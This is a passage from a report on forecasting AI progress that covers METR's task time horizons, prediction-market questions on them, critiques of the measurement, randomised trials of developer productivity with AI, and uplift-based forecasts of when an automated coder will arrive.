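The doubling-time question was still open in early December. A trader explained in the comments that the organisers take every model that set a record on release during the 12 months ending with the latest such release. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the release dates, then divide ln 2 by the slope to get the doubling time. Because the window doesn't follow the calendar year, a question about 2026 would have rested mostly on models from 2025 if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, and the answer would have been 3.7 months.

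Under the successor clause, the question moves to an updated METR suite if it is a clear successor "with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". The November suite comes from the same organisation and measures the same quantity, but it is not obvious that it qualifies, and Eli Lifland will have to decide. It includes more open-ended tasks, on which models do worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that most of the suite's human completion times are estimates. For short tasks, someone could compare how often the same model succeeds in each suite. No comparison is possible above about 30 hours, because the old suite has no tasks that long.

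His decision may not change the answer. On version 1.1, the horizon rose from about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is 2.2 doublings in eight months, or one every 3.7 months, which falls in the same answer range as the new suite's 3.6 months. This is only a rough check, because the organisers' method uses more than two models. The agreement is also partly luck, since Mythos Preview's interval allows a doubling time between 2.0 and 6.3 months. The new suite's interval, 2.1 to 4.9 months, covers five of the question's ten ranges. Traders had spread most of their probability almost evenly over the four lowest ranges, which seems sensible.

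The three-hour question is easier. The 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so three hours at 80% corresponds to about 15 hours at 50%. Mythos Preview was probably close to the threshold in May. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours. The question only requires METR to make the estimate during 2026, on any suite, so it does not need a successor clause.

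This question's three-hour threshold is well within the range of even the old suite, so a question about a high success rate can still be resolved after the 50% horizon can no longer be measured. One trader had expected this question to go unresolved, because the 50% horizon would become unmeasurable and METR might stop publishing.

The question's summary misstates the threshold as at least 80% reliability on tasks that take experts three hours or more. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and less often on longer ones, falling to about half the time at 15 hours. Taken literally, the summary would require a far stronger model than the question's title does.

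The February market resolves on the time horizon METR had reported by 30 April. Its prices evidently date from before METR measured Opus 4.6. METR's central estimate for that model was about 12 hours, so the market should have resolved to 8–16 hours. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which overlaps four of the market's six ranges. Traders who bet on 6–8 hours were wrong under the rules, though a true horizon of seven hours would still fit METR's data.

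The creator of the August market listed the doubling time that each threshold implied, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2.28 hours in August 2025. Reaching 16 hours by the deadline would take a doubling every 4.5 months. Version 1.1 later raised the estimate for the same model to about 3.5 hours, so a slower doubling, every 5.9 months, would be enough.

That market closed two months after the end of August, about three weeks before METR published its new suite. The best result by then was Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours", which falls in the 16–24 range if read as exactly 16 but could also belong in the range above if read as a lower limit. The rules refer to METR's "headline" result, but allow the creator to annul the market if METR stops publishing one and moves to tasks too different to compare. It is unclear whether the creator chose a range or annulled the market.

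### Cotra's forecasts and the METR staff poll

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this figure to 24 because recent growth might be faster.

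She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, ten months early. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the record set by a model released two and a half months earlier. She gave more weight to the individual results than to the estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it, but she doubted that METR could make suitable tasks quickly enough.

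The November results suggest that she was right to withdraw the first forecast. A horizon of 40 hours is at her January 80th percentile, with part of the year left. Her March guess looks too high on the same evidence, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or 4.8 months at the new suite's rate. But that guess can't be scored fairly, because she was forecasting tasks like those in the old suite, and the new one has more of the open-ended work that is hard for models.

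METR's staff had made similar forecasts. Late in 2025, a METR researcher informally polled colleagues about the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, and a trader reposted the results on Manifold's August market. Twelve respondents gave an average 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours, close to Cotra's. About half the respondents were technical researchers, and the person who ran the poll thought they expected slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

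Both percentages assumed that METR would still be reporting something like its current measure. The respondents gave only about a 60% chance that the question would resolve. Multiplying each percentage by that chance gives a 41% chance of a reported horizon above 16 hours and a 17% chance of one above 32. METR did report a comparable measure, and the result, about 40 hours, passed both thresholds. The respondents, who had made the tasks, were thus unsure whether they could extend the suite in time and somewhat too cautious about what the models would do.

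### From 40 hours to 200

Suppose a question asks when the longest 50% horizon will reach 200 hours, and the current record is 40. The number of doublings required is

log2(200/40) = log2 5 = 2.32

At 3.6 months each, the doublings would take 8.4 months. METR's interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which gives a total of 4.9 to 11.4 months. Counting from METR's publication on 20 November 2026, the central date is about the start of August 2027, with a range from mid-April to early November. The trend is based on model release dates, so the count should start from the record model's release, which would make all three dates earlier.

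These dates assume the 40-hour figure is exact. If the true figure is 20 hours, the horizon needs one more doubling, and if it is 80, one fewer. Starting from 80 hours at the fast rate gives 2.8 months, and starting from 20 hours at the slow rate gives 16.3 months. This second range is a better guide to how wide a forecast should be, although it still leaves out the chance that growth speeds up or slows down.

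The same line reaches a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) after 7.4 months. That would be mid-2027, more than a year before the earliest date in Kwa and colleagues' 2025 projection.

METR may not be able to measure either milestone with the tasks it has. The longest tasks in version 1.1 took about 30 hours, and METR trusted its estimates only up to 16 hours, about half that. The longest tasks in the new suite take 200 hours. If the same proportion holds, METR's estimates will be unreliable above about 100 hours, a level the trend reaches in less than five months. A question with a 200-hour threshold would then depend on a third suite that does not exist yet.

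### A few tasks can move the result

During 2025 the best horizons were mostly between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out late in the year that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but failed all six that take two to four. Those six failures made the fitted curve fall steeply, and METR estimated the horizon at 59 minutes. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for them.

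Small differences in score become large differences in time horizon. One commenter compared raw success rates of about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. On METR's chart at the time, Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. On a suite of 170 tasks, five percentage points equals eight or nine tasks. The commenter doubted that anyone would call a human engineer who scored 75% three times as good as one who scored 65%.

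The post also argued that METR's formula makes exponential growth almost inevitable. In reply, a METR employee fitted a different curve to the same data and still found exponential growth. Another reader assumed no overall curve and estimated each model's success only from tasks of similar length. This widened the confidence intervals but hardly changed the trend. The METR employee said the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and the models' raw scores have risen at a steady rate.

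These replies support the trend much better than they support any one model's horizon, and one of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number of tasks was among the method's main limitations. The objection therefore applies most strongly to markets on the best horizon by a given date, because they resolve on a single model. A doubling-time question is safer because it uses several record horizons, but a lucky result for the first or last of them can still change the slope of the trend line.

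### Training on similar tasks

METR keeps many of its tasks private, but it has published a short description of each task in HCAST, the largest part of its suite. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could use these descriptions to buy or generate similar training problems. Many of the tasks that take a few hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had said openly that it was improving its coding models at such work. The post warns that companies train for the same skills for their own reasons, so time horizons rise faster than ability at other work, but it does not accuse any company of aiming at METR's chart.

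The November suite provides a partial test of whether companies had only prepared their models for the old tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time on the new suite within the range of recent estimates from the old one. Such narrow preparation should have made progress look much slower on new tasks, so it is unlikely to explain most of the growth.

It does not answer the broader concern, because companies still train models most for software and machine learning. This focus may not be a problem for forecasting when AI will do more software work, since companies will probably keep training for what their customers buy. It is a more serious problem for using time horizons to forecast AI's ability at work in general.

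### Easily checked work runs far ahead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks time horizons differ greatly between kinds of software task, which METR's figure does not show. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considers tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated in 2026 that the 50% horizon on these tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected it to be about four times longer. He estimated that the horizon on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than METR's.

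By these ratios, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked tasks and between four and six hours on typical company tasks. The longest of these horizons is at least 40 times the shortest.

Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write tests for such a task and then keep improving its program until it passes them. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, and the AI can fix it. Easy checking also helps during training, because companies can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can mark. For some tasks, the company can mark answers during training, but the AI cannot check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt thinks most of the gap comes from whether the AI can check itself.

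He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality and he had to remind it to keep going. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days to slightly more than a week of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. These are one researcher's judgements of his own experiments, but the contrast is large enough that it would hold even if his estimates were well off.

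His ratios also depend on the success rate. He expected that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on the easily checked tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. A question about whether AI will complete a year-long software project by a given date could therefore resolve Yes because of one impressive program, even if most attempts at similar projects fail.

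Naam compared benchmark-based horizons with company records at an 80% success rate and found that the benchmark horizons were more than 30 times longer than those for work inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal, Naam also found that this gap had roughly tripled since June. Greenblatt estimated a much smaller gap and had seen no sign that it was growing rapidly. Naam and Greenblatt used different success rates and different evidence, so they may both be right about what they measured, but a forecaster can't confidently convert METR hours into company hours.

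Models are also improving at work that is hard to check. On METR's evaluation-design task, models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" but still did not produce a useful design. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A suite with more of these tasks will probably give shorter time horizons for the same models, so METR's choice of tasks can determine how a forecast question with a fixed threshold in hours resolves.

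### Long projects made of short tasks

Cotra doubts that time horizons will mean much for tasks longer than a few weeks. Several people cannot usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple game is a little easier to divide. A project of several months can usually be divided well, and most teams plan it that way. Few software projects may therefore require a year of sequential work in the way that fixing one bug requires an hour of it.

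If every large project were just a set of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some copies of the AI would manage the project while others did the tasks, and all would keep careful records. The measured horizon could then jump from weeks to years, and a forecast based on a steady doubling time would be far too slow.

Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and can do much more planning and record-keeping than people would tolerate, so she expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Greenblatt's two projects fit that expectation, at least where the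 results are easy to check.

Cunningham has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A job that takes one person 1,000 hours, but that a team could finish in 150, would then count as 150 hours.

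## Randomised trials of developer productivity

A time horizon measures what an AI can do alone, but most programmers who use AI work alongside it. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure the resulting speed-up, or uplift.

### From completion times to uplift

Comparing programmers who use AI with programmers who don't is a poor test of AI's effect on productivity, because keen or skilled people may have taken up AI first, and people choose which tasks to give it. A randomised trial leaves both choices to chance. In METR's version, each developer lists real tasks she plans to do, and a simulated coin flip decides for each task whether she may use AI. If she may, she can use any tool she likes, or none; otherwise, she works without generative AI. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time shows the effect of allowing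 AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, express that effect as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

Speed is the inverse of time, so

uplift = 1/(1 + S)

If tasks take 19% longer with AI, the uplift is 1/1.19, or 0.84, so developers do 84% as much work in an hour as they would without it. If tasks take 18% less time, the uplift is 1/0.82, or 1.22. The percentage changes in time and speed differ more for larger effects. Cutting the time by 50% doubles a developer's speed, and cutting it by 90% makes the developer ten times as fast.

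METR's trial used tasks that developers had named before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some earlier trials instead counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code or splitting one change into two.

### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour and asked them to split any task that would take more than two hours. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent revising code after another developer had reviewed it.

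Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Both the developers and the outside experts to whom METR described the trial had expected AI to shorten the tasks.

| Estimate | Change in time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| The developers, before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
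| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers were good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later recorded. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds. This is a reason to be careful with self-reports such as those in METR's (2026) survey, where the median reported speed-up was threefold.

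The 19% slowdown comes from a regression that adjusts for task difficulty. Simple averages give a slowdown of 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' advance estimates. The 19% is also the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which they did not always do. In the screen recordings that METR checked, developers did not use AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. If being allowed to use AI did not change how long those tasks took, using it lengthened the others by about 23%.

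The developers didn't have to use AI, so they could have stopped if it was slowing them down. They most likely kept using it because they thought it was helping. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all of that work and starting again without it.

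Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: this over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the code's size and complexity, the AI's unreliable suggestions, and unwritten knowledge about each project that the AI lacked. They found evidence against six, including cheating and the use of outdated models. The evidence on the other ten is unclear, and 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations separately.

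Critics pointed to the developers' inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was much faster with AI. But that is one person, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. Willison quotes a reply from METR's side that earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience of their tools, and that long use of AI might make people worse at working without it, which would raise measured uplift even if the AI stayed the same.

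The result seems to conflict with benchmark scores, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified yet did not help these developers fix bugs in similar projects. Early evidence from METR explains part of the gap. Agents using the same model could often write the core of a solution on their own, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench patches for METR later found the same kind of fault.

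Time horizons fit the trial's result better. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code, as METR's contractors did, a task that takes one of the trial's developers two hours would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was about one hour, also measured in newcomers' time.

### Why earlier trials found gains

Trials before 2025 consistently found that AI helps programmers. In the best known, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time than those without it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the largest, a set of trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Output rose by 26% on average, but mostly among junior developers,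 and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing.

| Randomised trial | Work | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2023 | One set exercise | Time | 56% less |
| Experiment from 2024 | Set exercises | Rate of meeting requirements | 65% more |
| Trial at a company, 2024 | Set exercise | Time | 21% less |
| Field experiment, 2024 | Developers' own work | Output | 55% more |
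| Three companies, 2025 | Developers' own work | Pull requests | 26% more |
| METR, 2025 | Developers' own work | Time | 19% more |

Better tools cannot explain the pattern, because the earlier trials used worse ones. Four of the five used models weaker than GPT-4, and the fifth, at a single company, did not report its models. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the existing studies as tests of code completion or chat. This is true of the earlier trials but not quite of METR's, because Cursor includes an agent that can edit files and run commands.

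The trials' different results are more likely due to their tasks. Writing a small web server involves no old code that could break, and AI models have probably seen many similar servers in training. METR's developers were changing code that had accumulated over about ten years, under reviewers with high standards.

The developers' experience with their projects may also help explain the slowdown, and METR has some evidence for this from its trial. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to the project, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that no agent could do better than a maintainer in a specialised part of the code. A trial with newcomers to the same projects might well have found that AI made them faster.

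Two further differences are harder to weigh. Some of the extra output in the field experiments may have been wordier code. Commercial interest may also have influenced the results, since *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, counts METR's randomised trial as the first independent one in its collection.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised. Because the studies measured different outcomes, it converted each effect into standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. METR's slowdown therefore looks less like an outlier beside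 other open-source studies.

Maier and colleagues also found that the average had not grown as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. This is weak evidence about the models, because a running average includes every old study and so responds slowly to new ones. It also cannot separate the effect of better tools from that of a move to harder settings.

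### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source developers. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they no longer trusted the method.

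For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This is an uplift of 1.22, with a range of 0.92 to 1.61. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04 with a range of 0.92 to 1.18. Both intervals include zero effect. The returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with the 2025 trial's, which ran from 2% to 39% longer, but the central uplift estimate rose 45%, from 0.84 to 1.22, in well under a year.

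The true uplift was probably higher, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two like the ones this participant described, which take 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 2.8. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR will measure an uplift of exactly 1. In this example a fifth of the tasks account for the whole gain, so selection can hide a large uplift even if it affects only a minority of tasks, as METR notes with some reassurance that it seems to.

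Developers hold tasks back because they expect AI to help a lot, but such expectations were badly wrong in 2025. Some of the missing tasks would probably have shown smaller gains than the developers expected. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have dropped out because of the pay rather than AI.

Agents made time measurements unreliable because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while she waits. If the agent runs for an hour and needs 15 minutes of her attention, she could report either time. For a task that would take an hour by hand, the measured speedup would then be 1x or 4x. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

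In its February post, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, though it also calls the method unreliable. These statements are compatible because the bias mostly hides gains. The 1.22 figure is therefore closer to a lower limit with a wide margin of error than to a measurement of what AI did for these developers.

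### Other trials in 2026

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a January trial that tested how well 52 developers understood their work. Those with AI scored lower, except when they used it to explain things rather than to do the work. Measuring only completion times would not reveal this weaker understanding. The result also lends some support to the worry that AI users may become worse at working alone, which would increase the uplift measured in later trials.

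In March, Anthropic began a larger trial with social scientists, many of whom write code to analyse data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 400 researchers got two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some.

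Anthropic recruited only researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, which avoided METR's difficulty with people who refuse to give them up. The control group could still use AI, so the two groups differed only modestly in their use of it. 42% of the researchers with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the others. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering free access to people who were slow to adopt, and its result can't be converted into an uplift factor like METR's.

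### The trial as a forecast target

Completion time on real tasks is much closer to what forecasters care about than a benchmark score. There is still a gap, because developers do more than complete tasks. If such tasks fill half of a developer's week, an uplift of 1.22 on them raises her overall speed by a factor of

1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.22) = 1.10

Even infinitely fast coding would only double it. Extra work for colleagues can also offset the time a developer saves. METR's measure includes the hours she spends on changes after a review, but not the reviewer's hours. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the companies' software output did not fully reflect the gains. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The companies chose when to adopt,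 so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it covers reviewers' time, which METR's trials leave out.

Trials are also expensive and slow. In its 2025 trial, METR paid developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks of about two hours each. That came to about $74,000, not counting the time METR's staff spent labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. The trial produced one estimate, with a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. By the time METR published it in July, Anthropic had replaced the models that most of the developers used. The follow-up appeared in the same month as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

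A trial also needs people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI improves. METR is considering several ways to address this. Shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the task would be artificial, as in the earlier trials. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less influence over which tasks enter the trial, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would risk being assigned to work without it, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Surveys and records of ordinary work don't require anyone to work without AI, but they give up random assignment.

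### Questions on the repeat trial

Few people forecast the follow-up. Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* (2025) was a market on the figure most comparable with the original 19%. Its creator evidently had slowdowns in mind, dividing them into five ranges but putting every speed-up of more than 5% into one. Traders therefore could not bet separately on an uplift of 1.06 and an uplift of 3.

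The market would resolve N/A if METR gave no comparable figure or published nothing before August 2026. In November 2025 a trader pointed out that METR might report separate results for returning and new participants. The creator decided to use the group most like the original one, provided that METR was comfortable with the comparison. The choice mattered because the returning developers' −18% falls in the range for speed-ups of more than 5%, and the new developers' −4% falls in the next range.

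METR published the comparison but called the data unreliable, so the market's creator could reasonably have chosen either the top range or N/A, which annuls the market. It is unclear which they chose. In September 2025, with four traders, Manifold showed a 38% chance of a speed-up of more than 5%. In April 2026, two months after METR reported −18%, the market was still open and the chance was 35%. Manifold returns traders' stakes when it annuls a market, so fear of an annulment should not have kept the price down. It is more likely that hardly anyone was paying attention, since the market had only 13 traders.

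The Metaculus question *How much will using AI add to (or subtract from) the time* (2025) covered the same trial. It opened on 12 November 2025, was due to resolve on 1 May 2026 and had one forecaster in its first days. Its title refers only to "developers", so the title does not make clear whether −18% or −4% should count.

Another market, hosted on Manifold, was on whether any trial before 2027 would find gains for experienced open-source developers, so its outcome did not depend on a single study. In September 2025, the market put the probability at 61%. The central estimates in METR's follow-up showed gains in both groups, but both intervals included zero, so whether the study counts as finding gains depends on whether the interval has to exclude zero.

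## Measures taken from work inside AI companies and research groups

METR's second productivity trial had problems because developers were unwilling to work without AI. AI companies can avoid that problem by measuring work their staff would do anyway, and several companies published such figures in 2026. Within a few months, the AI Futures Project was depending on these figures.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

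In April, the AI Futures Project still based its forecasts mainly on METR's time horizons. Faster growth in those horizons helped move Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

On 16 August Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue to the model and gave uplift the most weight. Their simplest version has three inputs: the coding uplift today, the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. Subtracting one leaves only the speed that AI adds, so an AI that makes no difference counts as zero.

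Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and five months. For uplift to go from 2 to 20, the added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log2(19/1) = 4.25 doublings

At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in late May 2028. The project's full model requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds only three and a half months. The doubling time matters more, because the 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys suggested to Kokotajlo would bring the date forward to November 2027. He chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

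The model assumes that the leading company's revenue grows tenfold with every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) argues that if price differs from value, the price is probably lower, because companies compete with free open models. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

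That apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic's growing share of total revenue. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic starts with a fifth of the revenue and grows tenfold each year while the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither growth rate has changed. Lifland and colleagues expected Anthropic's growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year.

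### What staff say about their own speed

In April 2026 the geometric mean of Anthropic staff's estimates of their coding uplift was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. The added speed (uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Kokotajlo gives a longer doubling time of 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

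Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth is real unless the exaggeration has also been growing. This holds only if staff overstate the added speed by a constant factor. Developers in METR's 2025 trial also reported an uplift of 1.25 afterwards, but the measured figure was 0.84. If Anthropic's staff were equally wrong at the start, AI was slowing them down, so their added speed was negative and its doubling time can't be calculated. The same proportional error in April would still leave an uplift of 2.7. The surveys are therefore better evidence that AI now helps a good deal than of how fast its help has grown.

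METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. METR concluded that the survey results cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer uplift from the amount of code instead. He started from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. A standard formula from economics, in which research needs both code and other work but one can partly replace the other, then gives an uplift of

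8^0.5 = 2.83

If AI writes twice as much code as a person would for the same function, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold useful increase, and the uplift is 2. A commenter argued that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double the output of both, so code output would not rise eightfold unless much of the code was wasted. Kwa presents the calculation as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

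The choice of starting figure moves the forecast a long way. The dates below keep Kokotajlo's five months and his target of 20, and count from mid-August 2026:

| Source of the uplift figure | Whose speed | Uplift | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up trial, new developers | Open-source developers | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| METR's follow-up trial, returning developers | Open-source developers | 1.22 | April 2029 |
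| Greenblatt's private estimate | AI researchers, all work | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | Programmers at AI companies | 2 | May 2028 |
| Kwa's calculation | Anthropic researchers, all work | 2.83 | January 2028 |
| Anthropic's April survey | Anthropic staff, coding | 4 | September 2027 |

Some of these figures are for coding and others are for research as a whole, so they don't all contradict one another. But the two from randomised trials, the only ones with a control group, give the latest dates. METR considers both figures too low, and the size of that bias matters most when the uplift is small. Raising the uplift from 1.04 to 1.22 brings the date forward by a year, about as much as raising it from 1.7 to 4.

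### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, drew on interviews with about 15 employees and on internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

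METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

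Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The data came from inside the company, but AECI is still an index of benchmark scores, so a forecaster who moves from SWE-bench to this assessment is still relying on benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

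METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It redacted most of the key evidence, with the stated aim of protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

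Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes what outsiders could have concluded without internal data. Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. In his view the scores of unreleased models rule that story out, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

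### What the November forecast took from METR

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to what METR's figures give if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 = 1.74

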